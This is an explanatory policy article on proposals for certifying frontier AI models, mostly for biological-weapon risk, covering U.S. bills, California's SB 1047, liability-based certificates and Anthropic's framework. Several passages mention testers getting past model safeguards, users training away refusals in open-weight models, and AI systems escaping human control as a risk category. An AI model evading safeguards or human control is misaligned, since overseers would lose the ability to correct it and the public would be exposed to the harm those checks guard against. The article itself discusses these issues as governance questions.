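# Certifying advanced AI models: what a minimal requirement would test and why agreement on one is hard

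## What it means to certify an AI model

Certification of an AI model is an authorised body's formal finding that the model, or the company that built it, meets a stated standard. Proposals to require certification focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count models no more than one year behind the best. The standard example of what a certifier should look for is biological misuse, in which a model helps someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen.

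When a developer wants to release a finished model, someone has to decide whether to allow it. In the United States, the developer usually decides. As of early December 2026, the country had no common minimum requirement that every frontier model had to meet, though the federal government intervened on particular models that year. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June as a result.

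### Tests, audits, certificates, licences and disclosure

People who argue about certification often have different instruments in mind. Five of them are easy to run together.

| Instrument | Who acts | What comes out | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The developer or an outside tester | A measurement of what the model can do | Nothing, until someone decides which result is too dangerous |
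| Audit | An outside examiner with access to the company's systems and records | A report of findings, with a level of confidence | Bad findings, on which the company, its customers or a regulator may act |
| Certificate | An authorised body | A formal finding that the model or developer meets a standard | No certificate; a bar on release only if the law adds one |
| Licence | Usually a government agency | Legal permission to build, release or sell | Release is illegal, and the agency can withdraw a licence already given |
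| Duty to publish | The developer | A public document, such as a safety plan or test results | A penalty for silence or false statements; a worrying result does not by itself stop the release |

A capability test produces a score, such as the share of expert virology questions that a model answers correctly. *Controllable AI* (2026), a paper on steering generative models with mathematical tools, contrasts such scores with certificates. A benchmark measures typical behaviour on a fixed set of questions, which a developer can overfit or game, whereas a certificate in the paper's sense is a guarantee with known conditions of failure. Those guarantees are mathematical, and so far they cover only single parts or properties of a model. The certificates that legislators discuss are weaker because they are judgements based on evidence. A certifier still needs to write down the conditions under which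 a finding holds, because without them the certificate provides little more than a test score does.

Unlike a test, an audit examines the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into a training run, from evaluation, which measures or characterises something about the model or the organisation. They also concede that an auditor needs meaningful standards to audit against. Without them, an auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises, but those promises may have been weak.

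A certificate becomes a licence only when the law forbids releasing a model without it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this combination of certificate and ban "approval regulation". They think a US agency would need new legislation from Congress to run such a scheme, and that the courts would probably uphold it even if they treated a model's outputs as protected speech. A voluntary certificate can also have force if the law attaches a safe harbour to it, meaning legal protection for those who meet a stated standard. For example, a legislature might shield certified developers from some lawsuits after an accident, which would give companies a reason to seek the certificate even if uncertified models were legal.

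The duty to publish, which is the basis of US state disclosure laws, is the lightest of the five. It does not change who decides whether to release a model.

### The steps of a certification

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) includes most of the steps below in some form. It adapts the American procedure for approving aircraft to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. A smaller regime would do less at each step but could hardly skip any of them.

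Certification begins with a trigger, a fact about a model that brings it under the rule. The usual candidate is a compute threshold, which imposes duties once training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Salvador uses 10^26, the figure in the 2023 US executive order on AI. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, an outsider can check it, and it roughly tracks capability. But compute is only a proxy, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as smaller models grow more capable. Salvador notes that by late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A trigger based on dangerous capability would track the risk more closely, but the regulator would have to test a model before knowing whether the rule applied to it.

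Next the tester needs access. Someone with only the public product can ask it questions and record the answers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also see the model's internals, training process, and governance records, and to interview staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the highest, which they think is not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) examines how much access is enough for a given finding, which is still unsettled.

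Capability tests come next. In biology, they measure uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with the model, compared with using only other available tools. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 15 in 100 do so when they also have the model. The uplift is five percentage points. It is also a 50 per cent relative increase, which sounds much worse, so a standard has to specify which figure counts and for what kind of person. A model with extensive knowledge of virology can give almost no uplift if people would do as well with a library.

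The tester also tries to get past the safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and account checks meant to keep users away from a dangerous capability. A very capable model with strong safeguards might reasonably pass where a weaker one with none fails. Safeguards mostly can't compensate for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because users can train away the refusals and leave the filters off. A certifier would have to judge such a model largely on what it can do. Brundage and colleagues limit their framework to closed models and say that only part of it carries over to open ones.

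Certifying a model means judging the evidence described so far against a standard. Salvador calls the list of requirements a certification basis and says each requirement should be specific, ideally a number, and demonstrable by a test that fails unsafe models and passes safe ones. The list as a whole should be comprehensive enough that a model which meets every item is ready for release. Meeting all three criteria is hard, because a list limited to what testers can demonstrate will omit risks for which no good test exists. A minimal certificate, limited to a few severe risks, a few developers and a short, defined test, deliberately gives up comprehensiveness. A shortage of good tests is a concern for any version. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the capacity to check AI systems is falling further behind what they can do, and calls for public, standardised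 tools to close the gap.

In Salvador's design, the regulator sets the conditions under which a developer may deploy a model, rather than only approving or rejecting it. A system for a company's own trusted staff can therefore face different requirements from one open to the public. He would also require approval before training begins because, he argues, a thief can copy a finished model before the company has sold any access to it.

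A developer who is refused approval will want to appeal. Mark and Scher think the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure poses little danger to an approval scheme, provided the regulator makes clear what developers are entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Time is the harder problem, since they doubt that ordinary agency procedure can keep up with AI. After a year-long appeal, the model would barely meet Brundage and colleagues' definition of a frontier model, or would no longer meet it.

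The last part of certification is renewal. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption fails, and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Salvador adds a power of recall, like the one the US aviation regulator used in 2024 when it grounded a type of Boeing 737. He points out that a regulator that can order a product off the market already controls, in effect, whether it can enter.

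### Aircraft, drugs and general-purpose models

An aircraft maker brings a design to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the two sides agree on ground and flight tests to show that it meets a written code of exact requirements. For instance, each emergency lighting unit must have enough power for at least ten minutes of adequate light after an emergency landing. For unusual designs the FAA adds special conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. A drug maker runs laboratory studies, then trials in patients, and then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers, by Salvador's account, have six to ten months to decide whether the drug is safe and works. In both cases everyone knows what the product is for, but a general-purpose AI model has no single intended use to test against. The same model drafts contracts, tutors children and explains virology, both to vaccine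 researchers and to someone who intends harm, and Brundage and colleagues stress that companies are building such systems into many sectors at once. A certifier therefore has to choose particular harms to test for, which means that someone must have thought of them beforehand.

### The licensing debate of 2023 and California's SB 1047

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States, and a year later Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The people who called for AI licensing in 2023 wanted it in place before a comparable disaster.

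The best-known proposals for certifying AI models came from a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). According to the law firm Pillsbury's account of the hearing, one possible threshold was whether a model could help create novel biological agents. When Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do, Altman said he would form an agency that could grant and revoke licences, as reported in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with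 the premise and said Congress should regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the technology itself.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page plan, available in full as AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. A licence would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. This was far from a minimal certificate, because it covered models ranging from GPT-4 to facial recognition systems and did not specify what a model had to score on any test. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed to this gap when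 it wrote that licensing would first require definitions of safety, responsibility and harm.

Senator Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Two years later, he and Senator Hawley were still only introducing a bill, and a narrower one. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing for weaponisation and loss of control before deployment, and would penalise those who did not. The Energy Department would run the programme and use the results to design a permanent one, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

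California came closer to a statute with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and build in the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have forbidden release where there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and required a yearly third-party audit from 2026. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to writing uplift into law. The developer would have judged the risk, and the state's Attorney General could have sued afterwards, so the bill did not propose a licence, though critics and supporters sometimes discuss it as if it did.

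Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that a rule based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. Both problems came from using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. Any state that takes that route risks preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, and a developer who sells nationwide may well prefer one federal rule to fifty state rules.

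The debate has since divided into five main positions. Some people want a short certificate that covers only a few catastrophic risks, including biological weapons. Others think a government agency should approve each frontier model before release, much as the FAA approves aircraft. A third group would have independent certifiers do the work, with public authorities supervising them. Opponents of any licence prefer disclosure and penalties for actual harm, and expect a permit system to slow useful work and protect the largest companies. A fifth group would regulate sensitive biological data, specialised biological design tools and orders for synthetic DNA before regulating general-purpose models.

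## The case for a short certificate covering a few catastrophic risks

Supporters of a short certificate want the government to test frontier models for a few catastrophic risks and leave AI's other problems to other laws. Four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, took this position in an April 2024 letter (Senator Reed's office, 2024). Their framework covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons, though they acknowledged that people also worry about disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, and thought Congress should consider those problems too.

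A regulator that examines only four risks needs specialists in only a few fields, so its reviews should cost less and finish sooner than reviews of everything people do with AI. Legislators who disagree about whether a chatbot is biased can still agree that it should not help anyone make a weapon, and the senators who signed the letter were two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent. A narrow rule is also harder to abuse, because an official who may test a model only for help with weapons has little pretext for delaying it over its politics. The claim that a narrow rule is easier to pass has the least evidence, because Congress has passed neither a narrow rule nor a broad one.

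Mass-casualty biology is the risk that most people agree on. Leading developers already test for it. In *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) found that the documents several developers publish with new models share a set of biological benchmarks. They also advised the White House to avoid "excessive regulations that attempt to eliminate all potential risks" and to concentrate on keeping weapons of mass destruction out of the wrong hands.

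The senators conceded that a dedicated person, especially one with some expertise, could already find much of the relevant information online. They worried about a single tool that gathers the information and answers simple questions from people without that expertise. Whether AI makes an attack easier is still disputed, partly because the barriers to an attack are hard to identify, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out.

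### What makes a certificate minimal

A certificate can be minimal in at least six respects, and a proposal that is small in one may be large in another.

| Choice | A small version | A large version |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | One, such as help for a novice making a biological weapon | Any injury to people or damage to property |
| Developers | The few that train the largest models | Anyone who offers a model in the country |
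| Test | Questions that a computer asks and marks | A trial in which people attempt laboratory work with and without the model |
| Failure | The developer misses out on a benefit | Release becomes a crime |
| Time allowed | Minutes | Months |
| Validity | One finding for the life of the model | A new finding after every substantial change |

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through a rule that covers about as few risks as possible. If a model could walk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction, its developer must have certain protections in place. The rule could be light or heavy in every other respect, since a company could adopt it voluntarily or a government could enforce it.

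Virginia considered a scheme that was voluntary for developers but very broad in scope. According to VPAP (2026), which tracks the state's politics, a bill introduced that year would have let private bodies apply for a state licence to check AI systems against best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. A verifier would have had to consider nearly every way in which a model might hurt someone. Legislators reduced the bill to a study. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) orders a commission to evaluate whether such a framework is feasible, and PRIA, a service that follows legislation, gives 1 November 2026 as the deadline for the commission's report. The Romney group's later bill, by contrast, listed five risks and included prison terms for some offenders.

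The six choices also constrain each other. A regulator that must answer within minutes cannot run a trial with human volunteers. A test that every developer must take has to be cheap, or it burdens small firms even if it covers a single risk. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on the grounds that regulation without them would punish start-ups and entrench the biggest companies.

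A model that fails certification need not be banned completely. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* suggests different thresholds for access through a company's own servers, for commercial deployment and for release of a model's weights. A rule could therefore be strict about releasing weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them, and lenient about the other two.

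### A free test with an answer in minutes

In a comment on Mowshowitz's *AI #64* (2024), an issue of a weekly newsletter about AI, a reader who had spent eight months building tests of biological risk proposed a test light enough for every company to take. The government would hire scientists to write and review thousands of detailed questions, and would keep some of the tests classified. Any company that wanted to do business in the country would upload its model's weights and code through a web form, pay nothing and get a result within minutes.

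Almost every model would pass. The evaluator expected the first failure to be an experimental model that one of the largest laboratories submitted out of curiosity, long before it considered a release. Taxpayers would pay for the tests, which the evaluator admitted would be expensive. The paperwork would be trivial, but the evaluator wanted governments to adopt a strict principle and treat new models as dangerous until tests showed otherwise.

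This plan needs no compute threshold, which the evaluator thought would soon go out of date. Helm-Burger, in *Nathan Helm-Burger's Shortform*, had the same worry about fixed thresholds. He proposed letting a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, set its own thresholds and charge fees for evaluating "mandatory permits for deployment". Fees would spare taxpayers the expense, but they would burden small developers in a way that a free test avoids.

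A test this fast could still check for practical laboratory skill. Critics had told the evaluator's team that high scores in virology show book knowledge, and that the real obstacle to making a weapon is hands-on skill. The evaluator agreed that a good test should check for both. Testers could stage experiments that go wrong, photograph and film them, and see whether a model can find the fault. This material takes a lot of time and money to produce, but a computer can then run the test quickly. However, the test would measure a model's answers rather than what people manage to do with them.

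Keeping the questions secret would be difficult. In the same issue, Mowshowitz discussed a testing platform that the UK AI Safety Institute had made public, and warned that developers will be tempted to game a test if they know exactly how it works. Classified questions would keep the certification test hidden at first, but a company that can submit as many versions of its model as it likes, free of charge, would learn a little about those questions from each pass or fail. The government would also be collecting the weights of every leading model through one web form, which would make that system an obvious target for thieves and foreign intelligence services.

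It is no longer safe to assume that almost every model would pass a test like the evaluator's. Most probably still would, but the strongest, which are the reason for having the test, might not. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than before (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Anthropic had designed those protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of mass destruction, and it applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

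The proposal does not describe what should happen if a model fails. A test of a model's weights alone does not cover the safeguards a company runs around the model, so a government would need a second procedure to decide whether those safeguards were good enough.

### The Romney group's framework and bill

The senators' framework would have evaluated only whether a model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before training, secure the model against theft and obtain a licence before release.

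The licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model could be released with open weights, while a riskier one might be released only to vetted customers or to the public in a limited form. The senators left Congress to choose whether a new interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency should issue the licences.

In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill added radiological weapons to the list and replaced the licence with a review that could end in a veto. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would run the review as follows.

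1. The office sets a baseline risk, which is a measure of a person's ability to create one of the five threats without a frontier model.
2. It designs an evaluation of how far a model's outputs raise the risk above that baseline.
3. The developer runs the evaluation, sends in the results and gives notice that it wants to release the model.
4. The office may open a review, in which it scores the results against a standard rubric. It has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish.
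5. If officials find that the developer has not sufficiently mitigated a risk to national security, they may prohibit release, and must explain why.

A developer could then ask for a second review and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with a 90-day limit on each. A developer who used all three stages might wait about nine months, which is a long time when competitors are trying to overtake its model.

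*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, calls the evaluation a "take-home test" and says developers would have a presumption of approval. The bill does not use that last phrase, but its structure supports it. The bill allows officials to review a model but does not require them to, and it makes release illegal only after they prohibit it. It does not expressly require a developer to wait during a review, although the department could have set timelines by regulation.

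Having the developer run the test would have kept the office small, and the bill authorised only $50 million for it. But the office would have relied on the developer's own results. Although officials could demand more material, no clause required them to repeat the test.

The bill's list of risks was short, but its other provisions were more extensive. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model could bring up to ten years in prison, and other violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. The definition of a developer included anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further for their own purposes), so the bill could have reached firms much smaller than the ones that built the models. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to check the identity of foreign customers. However, the bill set no expiry date for a model's approval.

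Romney offered the bill as a starting point for discussion. That term of Congress ended two weeks later, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, now lists the bill as defunct. By June 2026, House members were discussing a lighter approach. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a draft under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would lead work on voluntary standards.

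### Certificates that developers would choose to seek

Developers need a reason to seek a voluntary certificate, and Hopkins and colleagues propose protection from lawsuits. If a model helped someone carry out a biological attack, the victims might sue the company that built it. US law shields websites from liability for what their users post, but Hopkins and colleagues cite a Supreme Court justice's 2023 remarks suggesting that this shield would not cover text a model generates. A developer that had skipped the industry's usual precautions would be especially vulnerable to a lawsuit. Small companies might skip them because they could not afford the tests that large ones run.

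Under their plan, CAISI would write biosecurity standards after public consultation, covering both the tests and the protections a developer should add. A NIST programme that already accredits laboratories would then accredit outside certifiers, who would certify companies that met the standards. A company facing a lawsuit could show its certificate as strong evidence that it had followed best practice. Hopkins and colleagues expect this to work under existing common law, though a court could still find against a certified company. They also want Congress to preempt a narrow set of state laws, such as those on biosecurity.

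They want to use outside certifiers because they doubt that CAISI, which tests models in-house, could handle a large number without delaying launches. But they reject the version of this idea in a California bill, SB 813, which would have given certified developers a presumption of reasonable care against any claim for personal injury or property damage. Hopkins and colleagues thought this protection was too broad and expected developers to choose the most lenient certifier. A single federal standard would leave certifiers less room to compete on leniency, although some might still apply it less strictly than others.

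In 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio proposed government contracts as a second reward. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* would require independent biological tests of any model that the federal government buys or deploys. Developers that submitted their models for testing and dealt with the risks found would also receive liability protection. SecureBio wants standard tests, so that scores can be compared across models, and gives BioTIER as an example of what an outside evaluator could use. BioTIER checks whether a model refuses dangerous biological requests, including heavily disguised ones, while still answering the harmless questions that scientists need to ask. SecureBio would also keep advanced biological capabilities away from unverified users by default.

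The case for preparing all this early rests on a 2026 dispute that officials had to handle without such preparation. SecureBio describes how they grew worried that users could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. That dispute concerned cyberattacks, where a tester can at least watch a model break into a computer. SecureBio expects an improvised decision about biology to go worse, because the danger is harder to measure.

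A weakness of both plans is that a developer that expects to fail can decline to apply. That would be expensive for a large company with federal customers and a lot of money to lose in court, but much less so for a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing to the government. Liability protection also makes it harder for victims of an attack to win damages, so the tests have to reduce the risk enough to justify it. SecureBio, which publishes its own index of models' biological capabilities, would probably benefit from a federal demand for such tests, so legislators should want other opinions on which ones to adopt.

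### A specimen certificate for biology

The certificate below is an illustration. No government has adopted it, and it combines parts of proposals that were not designed to fit together.

| Line of the certificate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The framework from Senator Reed's office |
| 2. Tests for help to a novice in making a biological weapon, and for no other risk | The novice from Carnegie Endowment; the ban on other tests from the bill in the U.S. Senate, which allowed five risks |
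| 3. Compares the result with what the same person could do without a frontier model | The baseline in the U.S. Senate bill |
| 4. Capability test: biology questions and filmed laboratory problems, some of them secret | The evaluator's comment on *AI #64* |
| 5. Safeguard test: the model refuses dangerous requests, even disguised ones, and answers harmless ones | SecureBio |
| 6. Tester: an outside body with NIST accreditation, applying CAISI's standards | Hopkins and colleagues |
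| 7. Deadline: 90 days, after which a developer that has heard nothing may release the model | The 90 days from the U.S. Senate bill; the default adapts the presumption of approval described by Senator Hassan's office |
| 8. A pass counts as evidence of good practice in lawsuits over biological harm, and lets federal agencies buy the model | Hopkins and colleagues for lawsuits; SecureBio for purchasing |
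| 9. After a failure, the developer may supply the model to vetted customers only | The licence tiers from Senator Reed's office |
| 10. Expires after 12 months, or sooner if the developer substantially changes the model | None of these proposals; Brundage and colleagues suggested that audit findings should lapse automatically, and the 12 months are invented |

The certificate is short partly because it leaves the hardest decision, where to set the pass mark, to someone else. If a model improved novices' performance on a relevant laboratory procedure by two percentage points, the certificate would not determine whether the model passed. The proposals behind it don't set a pass mark either. The Romney group left the matter to rubrics that officials would write later, and Hopkins and colleagues left it to CAISI. SecureBio says policymakers still have to decide who may declare that a model has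 crossed a threshold, and what should follow.

Lines 3 and 4 are also poorly matched. The baseline is about what people can do, while the capability test measures what the model can answer, so a certifier would need a way to relate the two. Line 9 would affect developers unequally. A company that runs its model on its own servers could restrict it to vetted customers and keep selling it, but a developer of open-weight models would effectively be banned from releasing them in its usual way.

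### Whether the list would stay short

People tend to propose additions to a short list of risks. The senators published their framework on 16 April 2024, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied on 17 May with *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). MIRI commended the framework but asked the senators to include the risk that people fail to control increasingly autonomous systems. It argued that such systems could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well. The senators did not add that risk to their bill, but they added radiological weapons and instructed the new office to study unforeseen risks every two years and report to Congress.

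Bureaucratic habit could have the same effect. *AI #64* quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who warns against making procedural safeguards a team's only job. He thinks the safeguards then persist and expand with little regard to whether they do any good. An office that only reviews models would be such a team.

A list of risks can grow even without a new entry if its terms are undefined. The bill did not define "cyber risk," so officials might have tested for anything from an attack on the power grid to a more convincing scam email, although they could have prohibited release only over a risk to national security.

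The senators guarded against this by writing the limit into the statute. The office could not have required developers to use its evaluation to test for anything outside the five categories, so adding a sixth would have required a new law. This is a good defence against an agency that wants to expand its remit, though not against Congress itself. It would work even better for a certificate confined to biology, which has fewer terms that an agency could interpret broadly. The drawback, if MIRI is right, is that the office could not have required tests for loss of control until Congress acted, however strong the evidence had become.

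### What people would read into a pass

People may take a pass on a narrow test as proof that a model is safe in general. Governor Newsom complained that California's bill would give a false sense of security because it missed some models, and the same complaint applies equally to risks that a certificate leaves out. Even people who follow AI policy closely can make a narrow rule sound wider than it is. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie welcomed the Romney group's bill on behalf of an advocacy group as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. MIRI had asked the senators to cover something close to this, but the bill's evaluation did not test for it as a separate risk.

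A public seal would make the confusion worse. SecureBio says the framework under study in Virginia would give compliant companies a trusted seal of approval, to show consumers that someone has vetted the system. If that seal were based on a biology test, a parent choosing a chatbot for a child would learn nothing useful from it but might well feel reassured.

The certificate could list what the tester did not examine, though few customers would read the list. Under the Romney group's bill, the office would have told the developer the result without issuing a seal. The developer could still have advertised the result unless another law prevented it.

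Limiting the legal effect of a pass would do more. Hopkins and colleagues would limit their legal protection to biological harms, so a company whose chatbot gave someone fatal medical advice could not defend itself with a certificate about pathogens. Under SB 813, a certificate would have helped the developer defend against any personal injury claim. SecureBio does not specify which claims its liability protection should cover, so a legislature adopting its plan would have to decide.

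## The case for government approval before release

A developer that expects to fail a voluntary test can skip it and release the model anyway. People who favour government approval think no company should be free to do this when a model's failure could kill many people. They want a public authority that can stop the release, much as an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft.

Supporters of approval before release start from the limits of punishing companies afterwards. Lawsuits deter a company only up to what it can pay, and no company could pay for a pandemic. Victims would also have to show that a particular model had helped the attacker, which might be impossible if the attacker had died or deleted the conversations. A country can wait to see what goes wrong and then correct it when the harm is bad tax advice, but waiting is a much worse policy when the harm is an engineered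 disease.

The case for government approval depends on how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people, which is an expected toll of 100 deaths. A review that catches half of such models saves 50 lives on average, so a month's delay is worthwhile unless it does more harm than 50 deaths, for example by slowing medical research. If the chance is one in a million, the same review saves an average of half a life. Nobody knows the real probability well enough to choose between these two cases, so people who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about approval.

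A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it cannot take back instructions that someone has already copied. Approval before release therefore adds most for these hosted models when an attacker could get what they need before anyone notices.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wrote to Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. They called this a minimum requirement, which a voluntary certificate would not meet. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, goes further and proposes a compulsory, "holistic" evaluation of whether each new frontier model is safe to release, a much broader question than whether it helps with weapons.

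Supporters can also point out that the US government had begun deciding on releases without a settled procedure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the Trump administration's effort to remove regulation it considered burdensome. Yet when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites an 8 July report that the administration had since given the "green light" for a broad launch. According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Secretary what legal authority his department had used to restrict Anthropic's models and what criteria it would apply before restoring access. A statute would at least specify the authority and the criteria in advance.

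### Why Amodei moved from disclosure to a power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported disclosure laws before he supported anything stronger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have missed the most important risks. He thinks that under a fixed list of requirements, trivial items would very likely end up taking 95 per cent of the compliance effort, and says Anthropic has had this problem several times with its own voluntary rules.

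Amodei now thinks that the risks are clear enough to regulate. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how seriously frontier models could threaten computer security. He compares such models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants compulsory testing by a qualified third party, which could be a government agency like the FAA or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a release.

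His evidence concerns cyberattacks, however. He writes only that biological risks "may soon follow", so that part of his case is still a forecast. He says it deserves to be taken seriously because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology and a catastrophe could be much more severe. If he is right, it would be reckless to wait for a demonstration as clear as the one in cybersecurity.

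### How Anthropic's framework would work

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* alongside the essay. The framework would bind only very large developers, and only on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and AI that carries out research by itself. Automated research is included because it could make the other three risks arise sooner or become worse.

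Developers would test their models for each risk and publish three kinds of document. In a safety framework, the company would explain how it evaluates the risks and decides what to release, and would name the officer responsible. It would publish a system card, a report on one model, with any release that was materially more capable in one of the four areas than its earlier models. A release with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model would also need one. A risk report, published every six months, would cover everything the company offered to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it used only internally. The company would have to estimate how much danger remained after its safeguards, and publish enough of its reasoning for outsiders to reach a similar conclusion.

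The company would report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days. Once a year, it would also declare to the agency that it had followed its own safety framework, and it would face civil penalties for materially misrepresenting the facts.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, examine the company's most capable models and question the company. It would then state in a published review whether it agreed with the company about the level of each risk.

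Anthropic offers several ways to give an agency power over unsafe models. In the main one, the agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

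The agency could seek fines or bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could require the developer to restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue for each remedy, with temporary orders or a fast-tracked lawsuit when a catastrophe is imminent. They could forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, so that it could act only on the four violations. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions through fast judicial review.

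Suppose a company finds that its new model can help novices fix failed laboratory procedures. It adds filters, concludes that the remaining risk is low and releases the model. An evaluator later gets past the filters easily and reports a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency can then act on the fourth violation. But if the evaluator had agreed with the company and the agency's own biologists had not, the agency could have acted only if it showed that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. This limit protects companies from a hostile official, but it also makes the choice of evaluator extremely important.

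Anthropic says a government agency should ideally be able to do the evaluator's job itself. The agency could then make the finding that allows it to act, so the limit on its discretion would be much weaker.

The example also shows that the framework is far from approval in the ordinary sense. Anthropic asks for "regular" outside evaluation, built around the six-monthly risk report, but does not expressly require an evaluator to finish before each launch, so the public could use a new model for months before an outsider reviewed it. Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests something stricter, since an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft while the FAA is still examining it.

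### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells frontier models, so it would have to obey these rules, and the Commerce Department had restricted its products in the same month that Anthropic published the rules. A company in that position has an obvious reason to want narrow government powers. It might also benefit from rules that its rivals found harder to meet.
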